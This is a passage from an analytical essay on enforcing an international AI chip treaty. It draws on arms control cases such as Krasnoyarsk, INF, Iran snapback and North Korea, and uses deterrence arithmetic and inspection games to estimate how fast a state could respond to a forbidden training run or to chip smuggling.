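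This was possible because Iraq had just lost a war, had no veto and was under heavy sanctions. Even so, the Security Council, not UNSCOM, had the power to end those sanctions or order a military strike.

According to Roberts, the Security Council's members were remarkably willing to back the inspectors for several years. Then some permanent members began to put trade in Iraqi oil ahead of disarmament. American leaders also hinted that sanctions would stay until Saddam Hussein lost power, even if UNSCOM declared Iraq free of banned weapons. That gave Hussein much less reason to cooperate. By early 1998 the Council was too divided to use force. The inspectors left later that year, and their successors had still not entered Iraq when Roberts wrote in 2001.

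The exception lasted about seven years and applied to a defeated country. The equivalent for chips would be a team with the right to remove or disable any undeclared hardware it found. State A and State B together might be able to impose such a team on a small third country, but neither could impose one on the other.

### After detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised the underlying problem in *After Detection* (1961), when most of the debate was about how to detect secret nuclear tests. He argued that detection would not deter a state that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts).

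He expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He had little faith in world opinion, because people forget quickly. He also thought such sanctions would probably fail without military measures behind them, which he divided into two kinds.

*Restorative* measures put the injured side back where it would have been without the treaty. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If State B trains a forbidden model and State A doesn't notice or doesn't respond, State B gets ahead. If State A responds by training its own, State B is no worse off than if neither had signed.

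*Punitive* measures leave the violator worse off than before it cheated. During the Cold War, this meant giving up on negotiated restraint and building enough military strength to reverse the violator's gains. If State B carried out a forbidden run, State A might expand its own computing far beyond the old balance and persuade its allies to stop selling chips to State B for years. The injured side also has to accept what Iklé called a "double sacrifice" of higher defence spending and a greater risk of an arms race. To be deterred, a potential violator has to believe that the other side would make that sacrifice.

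Forty years later Roberts asked whether Iklé had been too pessimistic. By then the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own bodies for handling complaints. Sanctions had become more international and better targeted, and the Security Council had taken on a larger role. But governments were not much more willing to use these tools than in 1961, and Roberts found few cases in which anyone had brought a violator back into compliance, except where its government had changed, as in Russia.

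Later evidence casts doubt on Roberts's view that Iraq was one of two major failures, alongside North Korea. After the 2003 invasion, American forces found none of the stockpiles they had expected. Chayes suggests that the inspectors' presence until 1998 may have contributed to Hussein's decision to get rid of his weapons. If so, the pressure had worked, but the governments applying it did not know. Monitoring therefore matters after enforcement too, because a state that has stopped cheating needs a way to show it. A chip that keeps reporting could help, provided the other side still believes the reports.

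Ford said in 2021 that if a government is not willing to do something about a violation, there is "not much point in having good verification", or even in having a treaty. He regarded failing to respond to violations as one of the surest signs that someone was not serious about arms control.

Chayes partly answers this by arguing that verification also exists to reassure the states that comply. If State B has no intention of cheating, its reports let State A hold back from a large training run without worrying that it is falling behind, and both sides benefit without any punishment. Chayes notes that the bilateral Cold War agreements were rarely violated, though she credits deterrence more to the weapons themselves than to verification.

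Ford could answer that reassurance depends on consequences in the long run. If State A ignores one forbidden run, State B's next set of clean reports may be accurate, but State B has less reason to keep producing them. I think he would be right, but his argument requires less than it first seems to. He accepts that the usual consequence of a serious breach is that the other party is free to stop complying. State A can stop complying without a world court or the Security Council. But State A acting alone cannot easily make State B regret having cheated, which was Iklé's point.

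### Who judges in the AI proposals

Some recent AI treaty proposals would recombine monitoring and enforcement. The 2025 draft treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence would let an Executive Council disable chips when it could not verify compliance. This is stricter in one respect than Baruch's plan, which would have punished listed offences, because the Council could act without evidence of a violation.

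The Secure Chips Agreement, also proposed in 2025, has no central body to judge compliance. A chip would need a regularly renewed certificate from a counterparty, so the other government could presumably review the location evidence and withhold the certificate if it was not satisfied. This resembles SALT I, except that each side could directly affect the other's equipment.

Mark Daley's 2026 proposal for filtering evidence would change what the other government sees but leave enforcement alone.

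| | Who receives the evidence | Who judges it | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence treaty (2025) | The treaty's own institutions | The Executive Council | The Council, which can disable chips |
| Secure Chips Agreement (2025) | The counterparty | The counterparty | The counterparty, by withholding a certificate |
| Daley's filtered evidence (2026) | The other government, after filtering | The governments | The governments |

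A great power's attitude to the superintelligence treaty would depend heavily on the Council's voting rules. If it could block a decision to disable its own chips, the off switch would work mainly against weaker states. Otherwise, it would have to accept penalties it couldn't block, as the Soviet Union refused to do when Baruch proposed this in 1946. Disabling chips would also take effect faster than any penalty Baruch had in mind.

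The Secure Chips Agreement avoids that problem by letting each state stop the other's chips. State A might hesitate to use this power if State B could retaliate the same day. But the threat of retaliation could also make both governments reluctant to act on a real breach, and nobody could overrule a government that refused to act for political reasons. A shutdown based on a mistaken judgement would also take effect before the two sides had resolved their dispute about it.

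A treaty using reporting-only chips would most closely resemble SALT I. State A and State B would each receive the other's reports, filtered if they could agree on a method, and would take complaints to a private joint commission. With only two members, the commission could not settle disputes by majority vote, as the IAEA's Board can. The two states could invite a panel from other countries to assess the technical evidence and publish its opinion, which would make it harder for State B to dismiss a well-supported accusation. State A would still have to decide what to do if State B ignored the panel and kept its chips running.

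## Which breaches leave enough time for a response

Governments have sometimes taken years to act on a treaty violation they already knew about. A large fleet of AI chips can finish a forbidden training run in a month. State A's *response time* is the sum of four delays:

1. the interval between reports, since a breach that begins just after one report won't show until the next
2. confirmation, while officials rule out innocent explanations
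3. the decision about what to do
4. the time before the response hurts the violator or ends the breach

State B's chips report daily, so State A receives the first sign of a breach within a day. If State A follows the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable for declared sites, first asking for an explanation and then inspecting, it needs about 15 days to confirm the breach. Suppose its government then needs 30 days to agree on sanctions, and the sanctions take another 90 days to hurt State B. The total is 136 days, but State B's training run ends on day 29, while State A is still deciding on sanctions. Hourly reports would save State A less than a day.

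### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The IAEA's 2001 glossary sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect that a state has taken enough nuclear material for one bomb. The goals are based on the *conversion time*, the IAEA's estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
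| The same materials in pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

These goals apply to states where the IAEA has not ruled out undeclared nuclear material and activities. The IAEA's 2022 glossary keeps the same conversion times, although the agency now tailors its inspections more to each state.

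The estimates assume that the state has already built its factories, tested the process and finished the bomb's other parts. A chip treaty should be based on a similarly cautious assumption, that State B has its data, code and engineers ready before the first chip starts running.

Most of the detection goals are close to the longest conversion time for the material, but with metal, a state could finish the bomb parts about three weeks before the goal required anyone to notice. The goals also don't include time for a response. An inspector who discovers a theft of used fuel after three months has met the goal, but the bomb parts may be ready that day, which would leave other governments only the time it takes to assemble the bomb. Many of these goals are too slow to meet the stricter standard of timely detection, which leaves enough time for a response to take effect.

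The IAEA also distinguishes *abrupt* diversion, in which a state takes enough material for a bomb at once, from *protracted* diversion, in which it takes a little at a time. Its detection goals apply to abrupt diversion, and inspectors look for slow losses when they balance the material accounts. A chip treaty would likewise need frequent reports to catch training runs and a periodic count of chips to catch smuggling.

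### How long a forbidden run takes

For chips, the equivalent of conversion time is training time:

training time in seconds = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

The table varies the number of chips and the size of the run. It keeps the running example's assumptions that each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and achieves 40% of that speed.

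| | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips | 14 days | 145 days | About 2 years |
| 100,000 chips | 3 days | 29 days | 145 days |
| 1,000,000 chips | 7 hours | 3 days | 14 days |

The assumed speed is roughly that of an H100, and 40% utilization is realistic for a well-run cluster. Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 on up to 16,000 H100s. A bigger fleet might have lower utilization, especially if State B spread it over several sites, and the calculation ignores breakdowns. But Nvidia's Blackwell chips are more than twice as fast as the H100, so 100,000 of them could finish the 29-day run in under two weeks.

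The Llama model took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, which State B's fleet could perform in 11 days. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. State B would need nearly five months for a run that size. Companies that train the largest models can finish sooner because they have bigger fleets and newer chips. They seldom publish how many operations they used, and estimates for recent models are uncertain.

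Better algorithms further shorten the time State A has to respond. If they halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, State B could reach that ability in one week instead of the month it would have needed two years earlier. The treaty's limit would have to fall at the same rate to keep covering models with that ability.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 to 1990

In July 1983 an American spy satellite detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Construction had begun several years earlier, and the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* gave 1987 as the radar's expected start date. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed radars of this type only along a country's borders and facing outward, so that they could warn of an attack but not direct interceptor missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*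 (1989) puts the radar more than 465 miles from the nearest border, facing across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory.

Washington considered the radar "almost certainly" a violation in 1984 but did not consider it a definite one until February 1985, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev accepted in an internal note of 24 December 1986 that it contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. George Washington University has published the note.

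The Soviet Union stopped building the radar in October 1987, judging by the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. A later report, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, dates the halt to October 1988. The earlier account is probably right, since its reporter wrote while the halt was in force. Moscow then wanted the United States to promise to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years in return for demolition.

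Washington refused. In August 1988 it declared that new nuclear arms agreements, which Moscow wanted, would be "impossible" until the radar was gone, and said it might call the radar a material breach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Gorbachev promised in September 1989 to take it down without conditions. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted the violation on 23 October, and demolition began in May 1990, according to The Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

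The response succeeded, since the radar never went into operation. It is hard to say how much American pressure contributed, because the Soviet leadership had also changed. Shevardnadze told parliament that giving up the radar would save the treaty and open the way to a new one on strategic arms. The success also depended on the radar being slow to build. Work stopped more than four years after the satellite found it, in the year it was due to start operating.

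Some of the delay was on the Soviet side. Shevardnadze said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out, and implied that the military had misled it about the radar's purpose. Chip reports could help because, in the running example, State B's government gets the same daily reports as State A, so a general or a company would find it harder to hide a training run from both.

### The INF missile, 2014 to 2019

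The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that broke the treaty, after raising the matter privately the year before. Russia denied the accusation. By early 2017 American officials were saying Russia had begun to deploy the missile.

Washington spent much of this time trying to bring Russia back into compliance, and its European allies were reluctant to lose the treaty. Iklé had expected such delays. According to Roberts, he thought an injured state might value some long-term policies more than "countering an accomplished evasion".

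In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply with the INF Treaty. When the deadline passed in February 2019, the United States suspended its own obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. It left the treaty on 2 August and later that month tested a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had banned.

Withdrawal allowed the United States to build missiles that it said Russia already had, but it did not remove the Russian ones. It also came five years after the public accusation, and Russia had started deploying its missiles less than three years after that accusation.

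### The return of UN sanctions on Iran, 2025 to 2026

Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN lifted sanctions. Under the deal's *snapback* procedure, a participant could start a 30-day period by telling the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old sanctions returned at the end of that period unless the Council voted to continue the relief, as the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* explains. Russia and China could not protect Iran with a veto, because a veto could only block the vote to keep sanctions off.

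The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, according to France, but Britain, France and Germany did not start the snapback procedure until 28 August 2025. Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June. The three governments had offered Iran more time if it cooperated with inspectors, accounted for its uranium and returned to serious talks. They could not wait much longer, because the snapback mechanism would expire in October, as Davenport (2025) points out in *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*.

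Once started, the procedure ran on schedule. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue sanctions relief, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September. They included an arms embargo, asset freezes and a ban on enriching uranium, as Nichols (2025) reported in *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*.

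The legal step was quick, but implementation has gone badly. Russia and China hold that the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the sanctions committee still had no chair more than nine months into 2026 and could not work. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of the experts who would have monitored the sanctions. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reports that two weeks later Washington was seeking a new body to do the monitoring.

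The sanctions may not have added much pressure either. In *Impending Deadline for UN Action on Iran* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected them to make little difference to businesses that already avoided Iran.

They have not brought inspectors back to the bombed sites. In November 2026 the IAEA still could not say where Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Under the 2001 goals, inspectors should detect the diversion of such material within a month, but they had not been able to check it for about 17 months.

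Snapback is only partly to blame for the loss of inspections in Iran. Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, but Iran shut them out after the bombing that month, before the sanctions returned. A second war began in February 2026. Both attacks followed IAEA findings, and Iran has accused the attackers of using the inspectors' authority as legal cover. State B might also stop its chips' reports if it came to think that State A was using them to choose targets.

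In these three disputes, governments spent far longer deciding what to do than waiting for information. The disputes are famous partly because they dragged on. The private US–Soviet commission settled other complaints much more easily, but most of those were about activities that the other side was willing to stop or explain.

### Sorting breaches by speed

| Breach | Time before the violator has what it wants | What can arrive in time |
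|---|---|---|
| Smuggling chips a few at a time | Months or years | Fines, and an end to sales to the reseller |
| Building a hidden cluster | Several months to build it, then more to use it | An inspection, or sanctions already prepared |
| One forbidden training run | 3 to 29 days on 100,000 chips | A demand to pause, or a penalty agreed in advance |
| Copying a finished model | Minutes or hours | Nothing, so security has to prevent it |

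Smuggling is the easiest of these breaches to respond to. Suppose a ring plans to smuggle 20,000 chips into China at 500 a month, which would take 40 months. If BIS needs six months to confirm that chips are missing and cut off the resellers, the ring will have moved 3,000 by then. The buyer keeps those, but the response stops the other 85% of the plan. Under the version of the Chip Security Act that Rehman quotes, companies would get a "reasonable time" to check or repair a failed mechanism before telling BIS. If that took a month, about 500 more chips would get through here, while in the running example State B could finish its entire training run in that time.

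**A hidden cluster** takes longer to produce results than a run on chips already in place. xAI took about four months to install its first 100,000 GPUs in Memphis in 2024, and a government working in secret would probably be slower. With 20,000 chips, it would then need almost five months to reach the treaty's limit. State A might therefore have nine months from the first shipment, which is enough for an inspection and perhaps for sanctions, if it had settled the details beforehand. A government that responded as slowly as the United States did to the INF missile would act far too late.

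How much of the nine months State A has to respond depends on where State B got the chips. If State B took them from its registered fleet, the chips would stop reporting within a day. If the chips were never registered, State A would have to rely on spies and satellites, which might find the site only when it was nearly finished. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips and their supply chain to be more reliable than looking for secret data centres.

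A forbidden training run leaves very little time. The surest response is to ask State B to stop, which may work if a company started the run without its government's approval or if State B values the treaty more than the model. If State B is determined to finish, State A has 29 days to respond. A procedure copied from the Iranian snapback would take 30 days, even if State A started it on the first day. With a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the run would take less than three days, and State A would spend nearly all of that time waiting for a third suspicious report.

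State A could gain time by having the treaty ban an earlier, slower step. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did this by restricting radars, which could not defend a country on their own but took years to build and were easy to see. A chip treaty could require State B to keep its chips in groups of 128 with slow outside connections, as Scher and Thiergart have suggested. State B would then have to rewire thousands of chips before it could train efficiently. If the rewiring took six weeks and inspectors visited every month, State A would probably learn of the breach before training began.

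State A could also target the work that follows training. State B still has to test the model, adapt it and run it for many users, which takes chips and often months. Sanctions that take effect during those months can reduce what State B gains, although it will already have the model.

**Copying a finished model** is too fast for any response. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send in about 13 minutes. The chips' reports would look normal because copying a file takes almost no computation. Nobody could later prove that the recipient had deleted every copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitoring that site closely. If the weights are copied anyway, State A may be able to detect the copy in use, since the recipient needs chips to run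 it, but only if those chips report.

### Penalties agreed in advance

Governments can decide much of how to respond to a breach while they are negotiating the treaty, before anyone is accused. For example, the treaty might give State B 48 hours to explain why all its chips were under full load. If it didn't answer, it would have to power down half of them by day five and let inspectors confirm it. If it refused, chip-making countries that had signed the treaty would stop selling to it on day seven. Officials would then only have to judge whether State B had met each deadline.

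This penalty, like the IAEA rule that takes away a member's vote over unpaid dues, relies on a trigger that is easy to check. The penalty should also be easy to reverse. If State A stops chip deliveries for a week by mistake, that costs money, but State A can apologise and resume them.

When penalties are set in advance, State B also knows exactly what it will face for cheating. It may decide that the model is worth the penalty, or stay just below the level that triggers one. And a quick decision does little to speed up a penalty that works slowly, such as a ban on new chips. The treaty might instead require each state to leave a large deposit with a bank in a third country and forfeit it on the day it misses a deadline.

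### Sanctions that return unless someone stops them

Normally a government that wants to avoid trouble can do nothing, and the violator escapes. Snapback makes inaction work in favour of enforcement instead.

A treaty between State A and State B could use the same idea without the Security Council. When the treaty came into force, State A would suspend its restrictions on selling chips to State B. The restrictions would return seven days after State B missed a deadline, unless State A's government certified that State B had given a good explanation. State A's leaders could still overlook a breach, but they would have to sign a certification to do so.

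Iran's case suggests three further precautions. The procedure should not have an expiry date, which can push governments to use it before they lose it. The treaty should name the people who will run and monitor the sanctions, so that nobody can block their appointment later. It should also specify whether a state that has itself broken the rules may start the procedure. Russia argued that the United States had lost that right by leaving the deal in 2018, and that the three European governments had lost it through their own violations.

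Someone still has to start the procedure. Britain, France and Germany waited six years to do so, partly because they hoped for a negotiated solution. The treaty could make the seven days start automatically after a missed deadline, but a faulty cable might then put State A in a crisis.

### Short notice of withdrawal

Both the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the INF Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal. State B could complete six runs of 29 days in that time, while State A was still bound by the limit.

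A shorter notice period for withdrawal would help State A respond, but it would also help State B cheat, because State B could prepare in secret, give a week's notice and then start its run lawfully. Each side would also have less reason to trust that the treaty would still be in force next month. States may value that assurance highly. In return for demolishing the radar, the Soviet Union asked the United States to promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for years.

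Suspension avoids some of this problem. In 2019 the United States stopped observing the INF Treaty on the day it gave notice of withdrawal. A chip treaty could let the injured state suspend the training limit as soon as the other side missed a deadline, while still requiring six months' notice to withdraw. The daily reports should continue during a suspension, because State A would otherwise lose sight of State B's chips when it most wanted to watch them.

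Suspension would let State A start a run of its own, if it was willing to take the risks that the treaty was meant to avoid, but it would not stop State B's run. If State A confirmed the breach and began its run on day 16 with an equal fleet, it would finish on day 45, 16 days after State B. If it first had to give six months' notice, it would finish more than six months after State B.

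## How much deterrence reports can give

State B can finish a forbidden training run before any penalty takes effect, so State A would much rather deter it from starting. Whether the threat of a penalty is strong enough depends on four quantities:

- G, what State B gains from the breach
- d, the chance that State A detects it
- r, the chance that a response follows once State A has detected it
- L, the loss that the response imposes on State B

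G and L have to be on the same scale, such as dollars or points. With reporting-only chips, State B keeps the finished model even if State A catches it, so it gets G either way. Its average loss from cheating is d × r × L. The breach stops being worthwhile when

d × r × L > G

L must exceed G ÷ (d × r). Suppose a breach is worth 10 points to State B, and State A detects nine breaches in ten and responds to half of those it detects. L must then exceed 10 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5), or about 22.2 points, so the penalty must be more than twice State B's gain.

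An off switch also reduces the gain. Suppose detection triggers it early enough to leave State B with only a smaller gain, g. State B's average gain is then G − d × (G − g), and the condition becomes

d × r × L > G − d × (G − g)

If a half-trained model is worth 2 points, the right-hand side is 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8, so L only needs to exceed 6.2.

| | d | r | L must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 22.2 |
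| Reporting only, better detection | 0.99 | 0.5 | 20.2 |
| Reporting only, firmer response | 0.9 | 0.8 | 13.9 |
| Detection triggers an off switch, g = 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 6.2 |

Doubling either d or r in the formula would halve the penalty needed to deter State B. But d is already 0.9 and cannot rise above 1, whereas r has much more room to rise. Even perfect detection would only lower that penalty to 20 points. If State A can impose a penalty of at most 15 points, raising r to 0.75 would deter State B, but improving the chips alone would not.

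The off switch does not remove the need for a penalty either. Without a penalty, State B would still expect to gain 2.8 points from trying.

### What the condition leaves out

An off switch may fail. If State B has tampered with it so that it works only half the time, the average gain rises to 6.4 and L must exceed 14.2, slightly more than with reporting alone under the firmer response. The formula also leaves out the harm of stopping honest users by mistake, a main objection to off switches.

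The model assumes that State B cares only about averages. A cautious government may refuse a small risk of a ruinous penalty even when cheating is better on average, while a leader who expects to lose power anyway may take that risk. Being caught might also damage State B's reputation and make it harder to sign other agreements, which adds to its loss (L). State A might respond even to a minor breach to show that it will carry out its threats, which raises the chance of a response (r).

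Deterrence depends on State B's own estimates of these numbers. If it thinks State A will respond only one time in five, L must exceed 55.6 to deter it, however determined State A is. The Krasnoyarsk radar is an example. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) explains that American officials had thought such a violation very unlikely because they were almost certain to detect it. The Soviet leadership built the radar anyway because it expected an acceptable response. Deterrence failed because the Soviet estimate of r × L was low, even though d was close to 1.

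The condition is too pessimistic for slow breaches. It assumes the violator keeps the whole gain, but a smuggler caught halfway through a plan loses the rest of the gain.

### When each side can watch the other

The condition also treats d as fixed, but State B can look for a time when nobody is checking, and State A can change its checks to prevent that. *Inspection games* are mathematical models of this contest between an inspector and a possible violator.

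*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher 1962) analyses an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items from an assembly line, or of tremors under a nuclear test ban. The violator may tamper with the items before the inspector draws a sample. Rudolf Avenhaus, Morton Canty and others later developed inspection games like this one for nuclear safeguards. According to *Inspection games in arms control*, researchers have since used them to study how the technical and political sides of verification affect each other.

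The timing of inspections matters. Suppose State A may make one site visit in two months, and State B can see when the inspectors have been. State A scores one point for catching a breach, minus one for missing a breach and zero if State B complies. If State A always visits in the same month, State B cheats in the other. State A does best by visiting in the first month with a probability of one in three. State B then does equally well by cheating at once or by waiting to see whether the inspectors come.

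Daily reports avoid this problem because State A cannot use them up. Site visits still have the problem, so State A should keep one in reserve even when it is fairly suspicious.

Another version of the game includes the inspector's burden. Suppose State A loses 1 point for each proper check and saves 20 by catching a breach. If State B hardly ever cheats, State A has little reason to keep checking, but if State A stops, State B has a strong reason to cheat. In equilibrium, State B cheats 1 time in 20, the rate at which State A's expected gain from a check equals the point lost by making it.

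A bigger penalty, L, lets State A check less often but does not change how often State B cheats. Halving the cost of a check halves the cheating rate. This is a reason to use cheap automatic reports, separate from their accuracy.

State A can do better by committing in advance to how often it will check. If r is 0.5 and L is 40, State B gains 10 points from a breach worth that much but loses 20 on average whenever State A checks. State A could then deter the breach completely by checking more than half the time, as long as State B believed it would. A treaty could help by requiring both sides to analyse every day's reports. Otherwise State A might collect them for years and gradually stop reading them.

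Smugglers already tamper in the way Dresher's model allowed for. Some copied serial numbers onto other servers when they heard that inspectors were coming, according to an investigation by The Information that Gregory Allen cited in written testimony to the House science committee. The alleged Super Micro scheme used a similar method.

### What sanctions studies measure

Nobody has measured r or L for a breach of an AI treaty. The closest large body of evidence is about economic sanctions, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

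Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott counted 40 successes in 115 uses of sanctions between 1914 and 1990, or about a third. The political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of the 40, a success rate of about 4%, according to a summary in the Wilson Quarterly, *The Sanctions Dud*. Of the others, he thought that direct or indirect force had settled 18, that the target never made the concessions demanded in eight, and that six were trade disputes. Elliott defended the study, and Pape held to his view in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

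Much of this dispute is about which measure to credit when governments use several kinds of pressure at once. If a state gives in after sanctions and a naval blockade, Hufbauer and his colleagues may call it a success for sanctions, whereas Pape credits the blockade. State A may not care which measure worked, but it cannot expect sanctions alone to achieve what sanctions and force have achieved together.

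The larger Global Sanctions Data Base covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Using an earlier edition, the database's researchers found that sanctions had fully achieved about 35% of their stated goals and at least partly achieved about half, according to the New York Times (2022). Two of the researchers cautioned that judging goals and outcomes is partly subjective.

These success rates are not estimates of r, because the researchers counted only cases in which somebody imposed sanctions and left out those in which a government detected a breach and did nothing. The rates are some evidence about L, since a state that gives in presumably finds the sanctions worse than conceding. But a state that concedes after finishing a forbidden model still knows how to make it, so the rates probably overstate how well sanctions would work against a training run.

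It is also hard to estimate r from well-known treaty disputes. Some response eventually came in the Krasnoyarsk, INF and Iranian cases, so r looks close to 1 if any response counts, but it is much lower if only a prompt and severe response counts.

Famous cases may also mislead, because governments choose which violations to publicise. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) argues that publicising violations can weaken an international order, by showing states that cheating is common and by making each violation look more threatening. Governments that understand this danger reveal violations selectively. If so, with better monitoring State A could learn of more breaches but keep them quiet, and d would rise while r fell. The opposite can happen too, since signed reports might persuade an ally that would have doubted an intelligence briefing.

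### Threats that work before anyone imposes them

A sanctions threat works best when nobody has to carry it out, but a list of imposed sanctions omits states that the threat deterred from starting a weapons programme. The New York Times noted that success rates are higher in a database that also counts threats.

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) applied this idea to nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of American sanctions against would-be nuclear states more credible, and the United States began to use sanctions regularly. He found that sanctions have since deterred other states from starting nuclear programmes but have failed to stop those already under way. States that depended on the United States for trade and security had the most to lose, so they did not start programmes. Sanctions looked like failures because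 governments then used them mainly on insulated regimes, which they hurt least.

Miller supports this with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and with the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. It is hard to prove why something did not happen, and the main nuclear exporters were also tightening their rules in the late 1970s. But his argument fits the condition well. Congress raised r by writing penalties into law, and the threat worked where L was already high.

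His results support settling chip penalties before anyone cheats. They also suggest that the threat of sanctions may be useful even if sanctions already in force often fail.

### North Korea, 1992 to 2006

North Korea shows how little detection can achieve when r and L are low. In May 1992 it declared seven nuclear facilities and 90 grams of plutonium to the IAEA. By September inspectors had found discrepancies in the declaration and asked to see two more sites, but North Korea refused. After the IAEA's Board demanded a special inspection in February 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

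In North Korea's case, detection took about four months, but choosing a response was much harder. According to Koch and colleagues, the US government considered military, economic and diplomatic options in 1994 and found none that was both effective and acceptable. A war might have caused hundreds of thousands of casualties. Few allies supported even economic sanctions, and North Korea had threatened to respond to new sanctions with force.

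North Korea had broken its agreements, but it received an offer instead of a penalty. In October 1994 it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States, agreeing to freeze its plutonium facilities in return for fuel oil, two power reactors and better relations. The United States, Japan and South Korea had contributed about $2.4 billion to the project by the end of 2005, but nobody finished the reactors.

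The threat of sanctions may still have helped. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States, said sanctions were instrumental in bringing North Korea to its decisions. The offers and threats came at the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The freeze on the plutonium facilities lasted until the end of 2002, which was a good deal better than a war.

Meanwhile North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment, which it admitted privately to American officials in October 2002. It expelled the inspectors that December. On 6 January 2003 the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance, and four days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. China stopped the Security Council from considering whether the withdrawal was legal. The Council imposed no sanctions until July 2006, after North Korea launched several missiles. That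 October, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, 14 years after inspectors found the first discrepancies.

Stronger sanctions followed, but North Korea's government could pass much of the hardship on to its people while Chinese support and the black market protected the elite. It could also expect to bargain for relief. In 2007 the United States let it recover about $25 million frozen in a Macao bank, to help keep talks going.

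Koch and colleagues compared North Korea with the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq after 1991 and Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. They suggest the most important factor may be how much each side cares. In three of the four cases, the violator generally wanted to keep its weapons more than the others wanted to stop it. They concede their cases are skewed because every one involves a violation. In Germany and Iraq, the fear of detection and response had some effect, and when the violators were caught, they placated the other side by giving up part of their activity.

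### What smugglers risk

The same condition implies a very different policy for smugglers, because the chance of catching one is probably much lower. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure would be about a third of all AI computing power in China.

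Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which together alleged that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales. The results, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close for such different methods, but they are not fully independent because some chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

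Other estimates are lower but overlap. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024 alone. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

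Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about 25% of the diverted computing power, but allowed for 10% to 80%. It based the 25% partly on studies of tax evasion, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

Suppose a smuggler buys $10 million of servers and sells them for $20 million, the highest mark-up in the range Epoch AI describes. The gain is $10 million before expenses. If d is 0.25 and r is 0.5, the expected penalty must exceed $80 million to deter the smuggler. If location reports raised d to 0.9, the threshold would drop to about $22 million. That is a much larger improvement than State A gets by raising d from 0.9 to 0.99, so tracking exported chips could deter a lot of smuggling even if it would hardly affect a determined state.

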